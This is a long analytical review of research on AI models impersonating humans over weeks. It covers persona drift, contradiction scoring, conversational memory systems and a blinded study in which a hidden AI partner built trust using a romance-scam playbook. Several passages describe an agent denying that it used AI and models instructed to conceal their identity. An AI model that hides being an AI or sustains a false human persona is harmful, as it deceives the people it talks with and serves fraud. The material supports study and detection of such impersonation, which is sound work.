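Eighteen turns cover only a single evening's chat. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models over dialogues of just over 100 rounds, each a user message and a reply. The models played eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the boastful hunter Gaston. The user interviewed the character about its life in half the dialogues and asked for practical help in the rest, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon.

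Running a new long dialogue for every test question would have cost too much, so the researchers cut each finished dialogue at ten points, from no history to the full length. At each point, they asked the model the same test questions, each as if it were the next message. Comparing the answers shows the effect of the added history, because the questions and persona stay fixed.

Over the course of the dialogues, the models showed less knowledge of the character's background, kept to its style less closely and avoided remarks about being an AI less reliably. In the practical dialogues, the decline was statistically significant by round 7 and never reversed, while in the interviews it became significant only in the last rounds. No dialogue filled more than about three-quarters of its model's context window, so the models had not run out of space. The decline was smaller in larger models, but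 it occurred even in the largest ones.

To measure the change, Luz de Araujo and colleagues looked for word patterns that distinguished a model in character from the same model with no persona. By the final round, there were 41% fewer of these patterns (95% interval 37% to 46%). The characters' measured personality traits also moved towards those of the model with no persona. The models were returning to their default behaviour rather than becoming erratic.

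This is an awkward direction for an impersonator, because contacts and detectors recognise a chatbot's default behaviour as AI writing. Members of a repair forum also mostly ask Joanne for practical help, and the personas faded fastest in that kind of conversation. On the other hand, Gaston is a cartoon villain, while a friendly bookkeeper who explains jammed bobbins starts closer to a chatbot's default behaviour and so has less character to lose. The study relied mainly on a language model as judge, which agreed only moderately with a human rater on questions specific to a character.

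### Why personas drift

This fading is another case of persona drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that in 2024 Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds of LLaMA-2-70B talking to itself. Researchers have proposed several causes, which could all operate at once.

One explanation for why a model drifts from its persona is that the persona's description stays the same length while the conversation grows. The description therefore gets a shrinking share of the model's attention, the mechanism that weighs the parts of its context when it writes. A related explanation, interference, is that the model has trouble suppressing everything else in the conversation that pulls it away from the persona. Sycophancy, the tendency to give agreeable and expected replies, may also pull it away from any persona that is rude, chaotic or odd. When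 nothing in the conversation supports the persona, the model may fall back on the strong assistant habits it learned in training.

Length cannot be the whole explanation. Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared dialogues with the same amount of text and found that practical dialogues still damaged the persona more than interviews did. The effect of scripted questions also points to content, which seems to matter as much as length.

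The direction of drift may also depend on the topic. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured the internal activity of three models in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their usual assistant character when discussing coding or writing, but moved away from it when discussing emotional problems or AI self-awareness. This suggests that a conversation about Denise's biopsy could change Joanne differently from one about bobbins, though applying the result to her is speculative because the models in the study had no human persona to keep up.

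Newer models still drift from their personas. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, ran 1,200 conversations of 28 messages with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two smaller open-weight models, again playing people with ADHD. Without correction, the average observer score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 out of 54. Repeating the full persona description at intervals slowed the later decline by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22% to 27%. The benefit was brief, as scores held roughly steady in stretches with a reminder but dropped by about five points in stretches without one.

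The most effective method used a second model to compare the persona's recent behaviour with its starting point and write a short correction. This slowed the decline by 87%, but that figure probably overstates the effect, because the second model had access to the scores on the same 18 questionnaire items that the researchers used to measure the result. Even so, Leins and colleagues show that software around the model can prevent much of the drift.

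Developers can also train a model to be more consistent. In 2025, Abdulhai and colleagues reduced inconsistency by more than 55% by rewarding consistent dialogue. Their model, listed as Consistent LLM in the PICon table, gave a real answer to only one question in five and repeated 14% of its opening answers. It is unclear whether the training caused these low scores, but a good result on one measure of consistency evidently doesn't carry over to another.

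*SPASM* (2026) tracks drift by asking a persona the same questions about its worries, feelings and motives at intervals. It converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning, and measures drift as the distance from the first answer. This suits slow changes of outlook but could miss a changed fact, because "my sister taught me to sew" and "my mother taught me to sew" would probably have similar embeddings. Asking a persona about itself may also miss fading behaviour, as it did in *Stable Personas*. *ContextEcho* (2026) covers much longer interactions, with coding sessions of up to 9,643 steps, but its persona is a helpful programming assistant, not a human identity.

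### How consistent are people?

None of these drift experiments put real people through the same conversations. Someone with ADHD who describes a school day to a neutral listener might also show fewer signs of it after half an hour. Without a human baseline, a tester can't tell how large a decline would look strange.

The best figures on how consistently people answer the same question come from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They asked 1,052 US adults the same questions twice, two weeks apart. On 150 items from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and backgrounds, people gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. When answers differed, some people had presumably changed their minds, but others may have had no firm view or misread the question.

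Other measures were steadier. Personality scores from the two sessions correlated at 0.95, and choices in games for real money at 0.90. A personality score averages several questions, so small changes in single answers tend to cancel out. People's answers about basic facts should be even steadier. In PICon, people repeated 94% of these answers within the hour, and some of the other 6% were replies such as "I already answered that", which counted as inconsistent. A tester therefore needs a separate human baseline for each kind of claim. *Twin-2K-500* has more data for these baselines, since its participants answered 88 questions again after two weeks.

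A persona may stand out because it never wavers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models fill in workplace questionnaires using the profiles of real Lithuanian employees. The models used a narrower range of answers than the employees did, and simple software could tell the models' answers from the employees' almost perfectly (a median AUC of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). In *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025), AI answers to questions about the same trait agreed with each other more closely than human answers did for 16 of 18 traits.

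AI opinions are also too consistent with one another. In Park and colleagues' data, the average correlation between two survey answers was 0.12 for people and 0.36 for simulations based only on demographics. Giving the model a two-hour interview and survey answers from each person made the simulations less stereotyped and reduced their average correlation to 0.21, still higher than the figure for people.

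These studies used questionnaires and detected the difference by comparing many respondents, using software or statistics. None of them tested whether a friend would notice. Walt has no statistics on Joanne and may simply find her dependable. Someone whose views never vary would be easier to spot on a forum with years of posts from thousands of members.

The choice of baseline also matters. The people in PICon were describing their own lives, so comparing a system with them shows whether its consistency looks natural. People playing an invented person, as human scammers do, would probably contradict themselves more often. A second baseline of such people would show whether an operator gains anything by using AI.

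### Contradictions per opportunity

A raw count of contradictions favours personas that say little about themselves. Dividing by the number of messages hardly helps, because most messages in a chat about sewing machines make no personal claims. A more useful score divides by the occasions on which a contradiction could have happened:

contradiction score = contradictions ÷ opportunities

An opportunity is a message in which the persona makes a claim about something it has already made a claim about. After Joanne first mentions her family by writing "My sister taught me to sew," each later message in which she makes a claim about her siblings or how she learned to sew is an opportunity.

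PICon's published averages allow a rough version of this calculation. Its contradiction rate counts every turn after the first real answer, including turns in which the persona dodged and had little chance to contradict itself. If all the contradictions fell in real answers, people contradicted themselves in about 7% of those answers (0.06 ÷ 0.86). The figure is between 3% and 5% for the personas from Nemotron, DeepPersona, *Twin-2K-500*, and Li and colleagues. These four groups still look more consistent than people, so dodging doesn't fully explain the difference. The calculation doesn't work for the two fine-tuned groups, because their many irrelevant answers could also contradict earlier ones.

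For Joanne, suppose a tester reads 90 days of messages and finds 240 opportunities and six contradictions. Her score is 6 ÷ 240, or 2.5%. Another persona with one contradiction in 20 opportunities has a lower count but a score of 5%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 24%, so its record is too short to judge. The tester scores some real forum members, with their consent, by the same rules and finds nine contradictions in 300 opportunities, or 3%. By the total, Joanne looks human. Splitting the (invented) numbers by kind of claim gives a different picture:

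| Kind of claim | Joanne | Real members |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed facts, such as siblings | 5 of 80 (6.3%) | 1 of 100 (1.0%) |
| Past events | 1 of 60 (1.7%) | 3 of 80 (3.8%) |
| Opinions and tastes | 0 of 100 (0%) | 5 of 120 (4.2%) |
| All | 6 of 240 (2.5%) | 9 of 300 (3.0%) |

Joanne makes mistakes about fixed facts, which people rarely get wrong, but never wavers on the points where people do. The counts are small, and the difference on fixed facts could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09 in an exact test). Because one wrong fact can cause several contradictions, a tester should report the number of different facts involved as well as the number of contradictions.

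The score also depends on whether it covers the whole account or a single relationship. The contradiction about the sister lowers the account's score but not the score for either relationship, because Walt and Denise each heard only one version. A tester should calculate both kinds of score from the same record.

### A contradiction or a change in a life?

Over three months, real people change jobs, give up on diets and fall out with friends. If a tester counts every difference as a contradiction, the best score goes to a persona to whom nothing happens. A tester can ask four questions about each pair of claims that seem to conflict:

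1. Can the thing change at all? An adult's birthplace can't. Her job can.
2. Was there enough time? Joanne could move from bookkeeping to teaching between March and May, but not between Monday and Tuesday.
3. Does she treat it as a change? Someone who has left a job of 20 years would normally mention it, or at least have an answer when a friend asks.
4. Does the new version last? A bookkeeper who becomes a teacher and then talks about her bookkeeping clients again, with no explanation, hasn't changed jobs.

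If Joanne tells Walt on day 10 that she never drinks coffee and on day 70 that she is on her second cup, the difference passes the first two questions. It counts as a believable change if she adds that her doctor took her off tea and she is still drinking coffee on day 85. If Walt asks and she denies ever avoiding coffee, it counts as a contradiction, though a human might do the same, since people forget what they have said. An explanation given only after a challenge needs its own label, because a contact may accept an excuse that the record doesn't support.

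The tester should write these rules down before reading the record and apply them to the real members too. Two people should code a sample independently, without knowing which account is Joanne's, because a coder who knows she is an AI will tend to see an error where they would otherwise see a change of mind.

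## Remembering other people and one's own story across weeks

When Joanne Pruitt tells Denise that she is an only child, weeks after mentioning a sister to Walt, the scaffold may simply not have put the earlier message, or a note of it, back into the context window. Over three months, a persona's memory therefore depends mostly on what the scaffold saves and retrieves, and on how the model uses it.

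### Four ways to carry a relationship

The simplest design saves the whole transcript and gives the model as much of it as fits in its context window. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied ten people's real conversations with an openly artificial companion, which lasted up to 120 days. When a message depended on something said much earlier, a window of 128,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) contained the earlier message 45% of the time. A million-token window held all ten histories in full. One three-month relationship can therefore fit, though twelve might not. The scaffold also has to resend the text for every reply. The typical error is a forgotten fact, either because the message has fallen out of the window or because the model has overlooked it.

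After each session, a model can write a summary, which the scaffold then supplies in place of the messages. This takes far fewer tokens, but the model has to select details before it is clear which ones will matter later. A summary may reduce what Walt said about his sister's name and illness to "Walt talked about his family."

Retrieval keeps the original messages and searches them when a new one arrives. Searching by shared words fails when the question and the record use different words for the same thing. In an example from *REMORA* (2026), a memory assistant, someone asks about "tablets" and the record says "medicine". Searching by embeddings, which represent meaning, can find that record. But both kinds of search return their best matches even if nobody ever mentioned the subject, and a model that bases its reply on irrelevant passages produces an invented memory.

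The last design is a file of facts about the persona and each contact. A model extracts the facts from the conversation and is supposed to update them. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested six systems of this general kind on simulated users with about 1,500 exchanges each. The best system, MemOS, stored 74% of the facts it should have, and none of the others that the researchers could check stored more than about 43%. When a fact changed, MemOS missed the update 37% of the time and the others more than half the time. The researchers also had the AI side of the dialogue mention false details that the user never confirmed. MemOS ignored only 45% of these and saved more of them than any other system. These results are for 2025 versions, but an error in the persona's file can come back in every later conversation.

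A persona also has to remember what it has said itself. Many memory products were built for assistants, where facts about the user matter most. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a system called Mem0 in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*. It scored 83% on questions about what the user had said in a single session, but only 27% on questions about what the assistant had said. A scaffold with that weakness might remember Denise's biopsy but forget that it had said Joanne has a sister.

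Two more errors can occur with any of the four designs. If one store serves all contacts, a detail can leak from one to another, and Joanne may tell Walt about Denise's biopsy. The tests by Behnam and Bao and their colleagues gave each system one history at a time, so they could not detect this. Newer benchmarks include groups, and *MemOps* (2026) mentions one that covers several participants across several groups, but that benchmark tests whether a system recalls who said what, not whether it keeps one person's details from another.

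The other error is getting dates and elapsed time wrong. A model has no clock, so it can work out that five weeks have passed only if the scaffold supplies today's date and the dates of the old messages. It must still do the arithmetic and identify which of two dates is current. In Bao and colleagues' tests, accuracy on questions about time ranged from 17% to 90% depending on the memory system, with the same model writing the answers.

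### REALTALK: 21 days of real messages

Most tests of long-term memory use conversations written by models, but *REALTALK* (2025) uses messages between real people. The researchers recruited ten native speakers from the United States, aged 18 to 25 and roughly balanced by sex, and paired them for 21 days. This produced ten conversations, or two per person on average. Participants had to send each partner at least 50 messages a day and chat as friends would, sharing opinions and experiences. The researchers also encouraged them to include pictures from the internet without describing them. The rules let participants make things up, so some of what they say about their lives may be invented.

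A separate group of annotators then read the conversations. They listed the events in each speaker's life, session by session, and wrote about 730 questions with reference answers.

One of the dataset's two tasks is persona simulation, in which a model reads the earlier messages and continues the conversation as one of the participants. Models did this poorly from the history alone and better after fine-tuning on that participant's chats. This agrees with what Shi and colleagues found when they tested imitations of people on those people's friends.

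In memory probing, a model answers the annotators' questions about the conversation. Models of the time had considerable difficulty with this. In *MemUse*, Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026) later gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, the questions from REALTALK and two other benchmarks. It averaged 20% with only a summary of the conversation and 70% with the full history.

The real participants expressed a wider range of emotions than the speakers in model-written dialogues, and their apparent personalities varied more between sessions. This comparison is perhaps more useful than either score, and it is further evidence that a persona can be too steady.

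REALTALK has two large gaps as a test of impersonation. No AI took part in the live conversations, so a wrong reply from an AI never affected what the other person wrote next. The published results also include no human score on the memory questions. Quizzing the participants on day 21 would have shown how much a friend remembers after three weeks.

### LoCoMo, LongMemEval and their successors

The two standard benchmarks are synthetic. LoCoMo (2024) consists of ten dialogues, each between two invented speakers and set over weeks or months. The dialogues average about 600 turns and 16,000 tokens, which fit in current models' context windows. LongMemEval has 500 questions about chats between a user and an assistant, with histories of 115,000 to 1.5 million tokens. They test finding a fact, combining information from several sessions, reasoning about time, noticing that a fact has changed,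 and saying so when the answer never came up.

Scores on LoCoMo have risen quickly. In the original tests, GPT-4-turbo scored 32% and people scored 88%, according to *Beyond Recall* (2026). In April, *Synthius-Mem* (2026) reported 94.4% for a system that stores structured facts about a person. This doesn't show that the system beats people, because the human figure is an F1 score, which measures how far an answer's wording overlaps with the reference answer. Recent systems usually report the share of answers that another model judges correct, which penalizes different wording less.

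Bao and colleagues compared 13 memory systems in October 2026. The table shows five sets of results in which GPT-4.1-mini wrote the answers. RAW-RAG, their own deliberately simple design, cuts the dated transcript into short passages, searches them by embedding, and has a second model choose the 15 most relevant.

| What the model receives | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | Its time questions | Its questions on the assistant's own words |
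|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAW-RAG: passages from the transcript | 94% | 88% | 81% | 98% |
| EverMemOS: organised memories | 93% | 83% | 77% | 86% |
| Memora: organised memories | 86% | 87% | 90% | 79% |
| The full transcript | 81% | 66% | 60% | 98% |
| Mem0: extracted facts | 64% | 66% | 72% | 27% |

The simple search matched or beat nearly everything more elaborate, and it beat the full transcript. When Bao and colleagues had the search use extracted facts on another benchmark, accuracy fell by 20 points, and adding summaries lowered it by six. They attribute this to the original wording preserving order and connections that a list of facts discards. The model answering the questions is old, so the comparison is more informative about memory designs than about how well a current system could do. A stronger model would probably make better use of a full transcript.

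Memory systems have little room left to improve on these benchmarks, but much more on harder ones. MEME, which Bao and colleagues also used, includes questions where one change alters other facts. For instance, if Walt can't drive until his sister recovers, news of a setback in her recovery also means he'll miss the sewing-machine fair. With a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best memory system answered 9% of these questions correctly. The same model got 82% when the researchers gave it the right evidence, so most of the errors came from failing to find it.

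Other successors move away from direct questions. In *Locomo-Plus* (2026), as *T-Mem* (2026) describes it, only a story or a cause connects the new message to the old fact, so a search for similar text does not find that fact. *UTILMEM* (2026) adds whole conversations that share words with the evidence but are irrelevant to the request. In *LongMemEval-V2*, the official successor to LongMemEval, Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026) test whether an agent learns its way around particular websites. Their best system's score of 72.5% has little bearing on friendship.

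### A sister's surgery, from day 3 to day 40

Suppose on 3 March, day 3 of Joanne's account, Walt writes that his sister Ruth is having her hip replaced on the 12th. On day 9 he adds, "They've bumped Ruth to the 20th." On day 19 Denise tells Joanne about her own biopsy. On 9 April, day 40, Walt asks, "Remember my sister's operation? How long ago was that now?" The right answer is that Ruth had her hip replaced 20 days ago.

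| Memory design | What it might supply | Possible reply | Operation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent messages only | Nothing about Ruth | "It's flown by! Hope she's well." | Missing | Missing |
| Whole transcript | Both of Walt's messages, with dates | "Her hip? Not quite three weeks." | Right | Right |
| Summary | "Walt's sister had surgery in March" | "A few weeks, wasn't it?" | Missing | Vague |
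| Retrieval | The day-3 message only | "Her hip? Four weeks today." | Right | Out of date |
| Fact file, correctly updated | "Ruth, Walt's sister: hip replaced 20 March" | "The new hip? Nearly three weeks." | Right | Right |
| One store for all contacts | Denise's message about her biopsy | "The biopsy? Ten days." | Wrong, and a leak | Wrong |

Retrieval fails here because the day-9 message contains neither "sister" nor "operation". A wider search might have found it, and a fact file without the update would have led to the same mistake about the date.

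Under LoCoMo's usual rules, a model receives a question, a short reference answer and the system's answer, and labels the system's answer correct or wrong. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) reproduces the instructions. The retrieval system's reply would be correct if the question were what operation Ruth had, but wrong if it were when she had it. The reply about the biopsy is also labeled wrong, just as a vague reply would be, even though it tells Walt something private about Denise. A test of impersonation should separately record at least whether the reply has the right person and event, whether it has the right time, whether it invents anything, and whether it contains anything from another contact.

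Joanne could also write, "Remind me, was it her knee?" A benchmark would mark that wrong, while Walt would probably just tell her.

### When nobody asks

Walt's question makes the task easier than usual because it specifies what to look for. He is at least as likely to write, "Ruth walked to church today without her stick." A friend would connect this with the operation unprompted. In *Madeleine* (2026), a search put the relevant personal fact among its first ten results 97% of the time when someone asked for it directly, but 6% of the time when the message only hinted at it. Training the search on simulated lives raised the 6% to 28%.

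A model that can find a fact may still fail to use it in conversation. Sumida and colleagues ran a diary companion called Luke for four months with 40 users, who knew it was an AI. From 1,872 sessions, they collected 72 moments when a user referred to an earlier conversation. Given the full history, GPT-4.1-mini correctly answered 79% of direct questions about those earlier conversations, but its natural replies mentioned only 8% of the same facts. That gap overstates the problem, since a friend who recited every known fact about Ruth's hip would sound strange. Only 22% of the replies showed any memory of the subject, which is a fairer measure. Of all the replies, 39% were warm but generic and 24% invented details.

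Better systems narrow the gap. Given only a summary, GPT-5.5 showed memory of the subject in 53% of cases, and adding Mem0 to the older model raised its rate to 58%. With more history, every model scored over 30 points higher on direct questions, but its replies did not consistently improve. A LoCoMo score is therefore a poor guide to how a persona will respond to news of Ruth's walk.

The opposite mistake is to bring up the past when nothing calls for it. Behnam and colleagues found that only 3.4% of people's messages needed anything from outside the current thread. When one did, the oldest message it needed was typically more than 2,000 messages back. A model that looked for these cases using only the latest few messages caught 6 of 40 and wrongly flagged 40 others. When the researchers supplied ten earlier messages regardless of relevance, models referred to the past in 61% of cases where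 they had no reason to. Sumida and colleagues found that users were about half a standard deviation less satisfied than usual in the eight rated sessions where Luke raised an old subject at a bad moment. The sample is small, and none of these users was wondering whether Luke was human.

### What a high memory score is worth

A close relationship requires some recall. Over 90 days Walt will mention Ruth often, and a friend who has to be told about the operation from scratch each time will not seem to be listening, or to be a real friend. A system that fails LoCoMo's simple questions with the scaffold it would use in practice is therefore unlikely to sustain a close relationship, although it could still run an account that only swaps repair tips.

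The reverse inference is much weaker. Every wrong answer on a benchmark loses the same one point out of 1,540, but in a relationship the harm depends on the mistake and on who notices it. Joanne could forget thirty small things without consequence and lose two friends by mentioning the biopsy once. Average accuracy doesn't measure the hazard of exposure, and nobody has published a figure for converting one into the other.

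Benchmarks also don't include anyone with a reason to doubt the answers. A suspicious Walt could ask Joanne about a brother he has never had and see whether she claims to remember him. LoCoMo contains questions with false premises, but *The Sleeping Agent* (2026) leaves them out of its main score because the marking rewards a system for saying that it has no information, so a system that had forgotten everything would do very well on those questions. Testers could fix this by mixing false memories with true ones and requiring the system to tell them apart. The agent in the seven-day study, *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, talked to people who had not been told what it was, but it never had to remember anything for longer than a week.

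Perfect recall is also the wrong target. After five weeks, many people would forget the date of a forum friend's sister's operation, and some would forget the operation itself. Someone who gives the exact date each time may seem attentive at first but odd by the tenth time. But people who chat in writing can scroll up, so a good memory for old messages is less suspicious online than in person. An experiment could measure how much people remember and how often they check. Pairs of people could message each other for 40 days, as REALTALK's participants did for 21, and then answer questions about the first week, half of them with the chat open and half without.

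## Winning trust over seven days: the blinded study of hidden AI partners

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* tested an AI agent on people who could grow fond of its persona or begin to doubt it, which memory benchmarks do not do. Volunteers chatted for a week with two partners, a trained human and the AI agent, and the researchers let them believe that both were human. The study grew out of research on romance-baiting, a fraud in which scammers build a friendship or romance by text for weeks before steering the victim towards a fake investment. The researchers wanted to know whether an AI system could build trust in this way.

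### The week and its rules

The researchers recruited 36 volunteers from a university community and its networks. Four took part in a pilot, 32 enrolled in the main study and 22 finished it. Those who finished were 14 women and eight men from 12 countries, aged 18 to over 65. They thought the study was about how people form relationships online. Each had to chat with each partner on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day, using only text.

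The human partners worked at the first author's university, chatted as part of their normal duties and had six hours of training over two days. They and the AI partner had similar personas and followed the same general seven-day plan, which the researchers based on scammers' playbooks and victims' chats. Partners presented themselves as the opposite sex to the participant, but the conversations had to stay platonic. The AI partner's topics became more personal as the week went on. On day 4 it pretended to be ill, which invited sympathy. On day 5 it mentioned helping a friend improve an app, and on day 7 it asked the participant to install the app, which was harmless.

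An ethics board approved the deception on the grounds that telling participants would have defeated the study's purpose and that the risk was no greater than in everyday online messaging. The researchers screened volunteers for severe distress, set up keyword alerts and had a person review the chats twice a day. A moderate warning sign would have paused both chats and led to a phone call that day, and a severe one would have ended the session with a referral to counselling. Neither happened. Participants learned of the deception immediately afterwards and could have their data deleted. The researchers kept the study to a week partly to limit attachment, but some formed anyway, and one participant wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

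### How the agent worked

Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the conversation, while GPT-4o wrote summaries, handled management tasks and took over during outages. Newer models have since surpassed both. The scaffold had four modules:

- **Maintenance** prepared the model's context each morning. It contained the persona, the plan for the day, a summary of each earlier day and the last 20 messages.
- **Dialogue** read incoming messages and wrote replies, sometimes adding an emoji reaction.
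- **Humanisation** made the replies look like casual texting and delayed them.
- **Re-engagement** acted after a long silence. A model judged whether the participant seemed open to more conversation and, if so, sent a light message to restart it.

The agent also kept regular hours and went offline overnight. Its memory used the summary design, and a week produces only seven short summaries, which fit in any modern context window. The study therefore provides little evidence of what the same design would forget in three months. The agent was only partly independent, since it handled individual messages by itself but people had written its persona and chosen its topics for each day.

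### Trust, and a request to install an app

At the end of the week, before learning about the AI, participants rated each partner on four short scales. Each scale had a few statements, with five levels of agreement to choose from. The overall score is the average of the four scales.

| Scale | What it covers | AI partner's lead, in standard deviations | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Feeling safe to confide | 0.70 | 0.004 |
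| Connection | Feeling closer and less lonely | 0.54 | 0.020 |
| Reliableness | Expecting promises to be kept | 0.40 | 0.076 |
| Online trust | Being comfortable sharing personal details | 0.39 | 0.085 |
| Overall | All four | 0.64 | 0.007 |

The paper labels these effect sizes r, but with 22 people they match the p-values only if they are Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. If the differences follow a normal distribution, an overall d of 0.64 would mean that about three in four people trusted the AI partner more. The 95% interval is wide, roughly 0.2 to 1.1. After a standard correction for testing four scales, only emotional trust remains significant, which fits participants' comments that the AI partner was a good listener.

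About ten of the 22 participants (46%) agreed to install an app for the AI partner, and about four (18%) agreed for the human. The paper reports this difference as significant but gives no test. Because the same people received both requests, significance depends on how many agreed to both. If all four who agreed for the human also agreed for the AI, an exact test gives p = 0.03. With any less overlap, p is between 0.07 and 0.18. The human also recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool, each with its own pretext, so some people may have found the productivity tool more useful. Swapping the apps between partners for half the participants would have removed this problem.

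The AI partner may have won more trust because it wrote better or because it was more persistent. Participants typically sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. It replied within minutes and restarted lapsed conversations. The human partners chatted during working time, with no competing duties, so a lack of time probably doesn't explain the gap, but they may have made less effort to keep conversations going. The AI's persistence is a real advantage for anyone operating the system. But a scam worker with a strict quota also has to be persistent, so an AI system's advantage over that worker might be smaller.

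In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human partners without differences in timing or persistence. In their preregistered experiments, 492 students exchanged answers to set questions with a partner for 15 minutes. The partner's answers had been written in advance, either by one of six real students or by Google's PaLM 2 playing one of six invented ones, and appeared at the same pace in both cases. Among participants who believed they had a human partner, the AI's answers to personal questions produced more closeness than the students' answers (4.48 against 3.85 on a nine-step scale, p = 0.028). The AI characters had revealed more about themselves. On small-talk questions, the students' answers produced more closeness, but the difference was not significant. Text alone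 can therefore give an AI an advantage, at least when the conversation is personal. It is unclear whether that closeness changes behaviour, because nearly half the participants sent their partner the maximum amount in a money game, which made the game useless as a measure of trust.

The advantage doesn't appear in every study. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) placed undisclosed AI agents in three-person teams that worked together by text. Participants trusted the AI teammates slightly less than the human ones, at 5.22 against 5.47 out of seven. Agents instructed to be supportive scored 5.57, close to the human score, while those instructed to disagree scored 4.87. The AI partner in the week-long study was supportive by design, and a persona that has to argue with people might not earn as much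 trust.

### Mistakes, doubts and a direct question

The agent forgot a participant's name and, another time, introduced itself again to someone it already knew. Participants accepted its excuses, such as being forgetful that day. Even an obvious mistake may therefore do a persona little harm, at least in the first week and with someone who likes it.

Some participants briefly doubted that the AI partner was human, usually because it seemed to know so much. The paper reports that nearly all of them eventually decided it was human, but not how many had doubts or how many kept them. The missing counts matter for estimating the hazard, because even one lasting suspicion among 22 people would be a rate of about 5% per week.

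One participant asked the partner whether he was using AI to answer. The partner replied that he was typing between work projects, and the participant became more convinced that he was human. An honest answer at that point could have ended the impersonation.

The researchers tested this separately by giving the agent's instructions to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7. They asked each model five plain questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each in fresh sessions. None of the 300 replies disclosed that the writer was an AI. Because the instructions told the models to hide that they were AIs, the test measured how easily an operator can switch disclosure off, not what models do by default.

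Larger tests in 2026 covered both situations. *RealityTest* put direct questions written by real people to 17 text models. When the models had a role to play but no instruction about their identity, they disclosed that they were AI in 8% to 92% of replies, depending on the model. GPT-4o did so in 13% of replies and the newer GPT-5.1 in 86%. When instructed to hide that they were AI, even the best-performing text and speech models disclosed it in only 3% to 27% of replies.

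For text models, the wording of the question explained more of the variation in replies (26%) than the choice of model did (18%), so five questions are a small sample even if all five gave the same result. Adding 20 turns of earlier conversation raised disclosure in some scenarios and lowered it in others, so a model's answer to a first message is a poor predictor of its answer later in a conversation. None of these tests lasted beyond a single session.

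Instructions can also encourage honesty. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, telling models to answer honestly if asked about their true nature raised disclosure from 23% to 67%, while a general instruction to be honest raised it only to 26%. The more specific instruction could help a company that gives its chatbot a professional role without intending to deceive anyone. It is much less useful against an operator who wants to deceive users, because when Gausen and colleagues combined an instruction to disclose with one to hide, the models disclosed less than 25% of the time.

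### Why 20 of 22 could pick out the AI

After answering the trust questions, participants learned that one partner had been an AI and chose which one they thought it was. They had confided in the AI, and almost all had taken it for human, but 20 of the 22 now identified it correctly. Guessing would produce 20 or more correct answers only about six times in 100,000.

The researchers attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to see something as obvious once you know it. They think participants looked back at oddities they had missed or excused and now saw them as signs of a machine. This could explain why the answer felt obvious, but it can't by itself explain why participants chose correctly. If the two partners had seemed equally human, people searching their memories would have found such signs in the human about as often as in the AI, and about half would have chosen wrongly. So the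 partners must have differed in some way that participants could remember.

The rival explanation is that the cues were there all week, but participants had no reason to use them. During the week, they were more like forum members, who have little reason to suspect anyone. After the reveal, they were in the position of a Turing test interrogator, who knows that one of two partners is a machine. This would explain much of why they had almost no suspicion before the reveal but made near-perfect choices afterwards.

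Some direct evidence suggests that people need a prompt before they suspect AI. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) found that readers with no information about AI use assume the sender wrote a message personally. When the researchers raised the possibility of AI, readers judged the writer more harshly, as if they thought there was a 19% chance that AI had written the message. Kleinert and colleagues recruited 359 people for their first study and excluded only six for expressing doubts about having a live partner.

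But giving people a reason to think about AI isn't always enough for them to detect it. After the teamwork, Yan and colleagues asked participants to label each teammate as human, AI or "not sure". Participants labelled 32% of the AI teammates as AI, but also 28% of the humans, so they did no better than chance. Software could tell the two apart very accurately from the same conversations, so useful cues were there. People relied instead on cues such as speed and fluency, which had little to do with who was writing.

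Participants in the week-long study had several advantages over these teammates. They had talked for a week, had a human partner to compare with, and knew that exactly one of the two was an AI. The message that told them about the AI also gave them a hint by describing it as "designed to build trust". Someone with one warm, attentive partner and one who wrote less could have used that hint to identify the AI without noticing anything machine-like. This third explanation fits the result as well as the other two. If it is correct, the 20 correct answers are little evidence of how detectable the AI was.

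Asking participants about suspicion before the reveal avoids the hint that the reveal gives them. Wellyanto and colleagues did this after their game, in which an AI imitated one of the researchers to 20 of his friends. Six of the 20 (30%) said they had suspected an AI. The question itself may have prompted some of these answers, and the researchers had no comparable figure for people who had met only humans. Without one, the 30% doesn't show that participants detected the AI, since Yan and colleagues' participants labelled 28% of human teammates as AI.

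### An experiment that could settle it

To separate these explanations, researchers could repeat the week-long study and vary what they tell participants before they answer. Each participant would first rate how likely each partner was to be an AI, from 0 to 100, and then say which partner seemed more likely to be one.

| Group | Partners | What participants hear first |
|---|---|---|
| A | One human, one AI | Nothing about AI; the questions appear among many others |
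| B | One human, one AI | Some people in the study had an AI partner |
| C | One human, one AI | Exactly one of your partners was an AI |
| D | One human, one AI | The same as C, plus the words "designed to build trust" |
| E | Two humans | The same as B |
| F | Two humans | The same as C, which is false |

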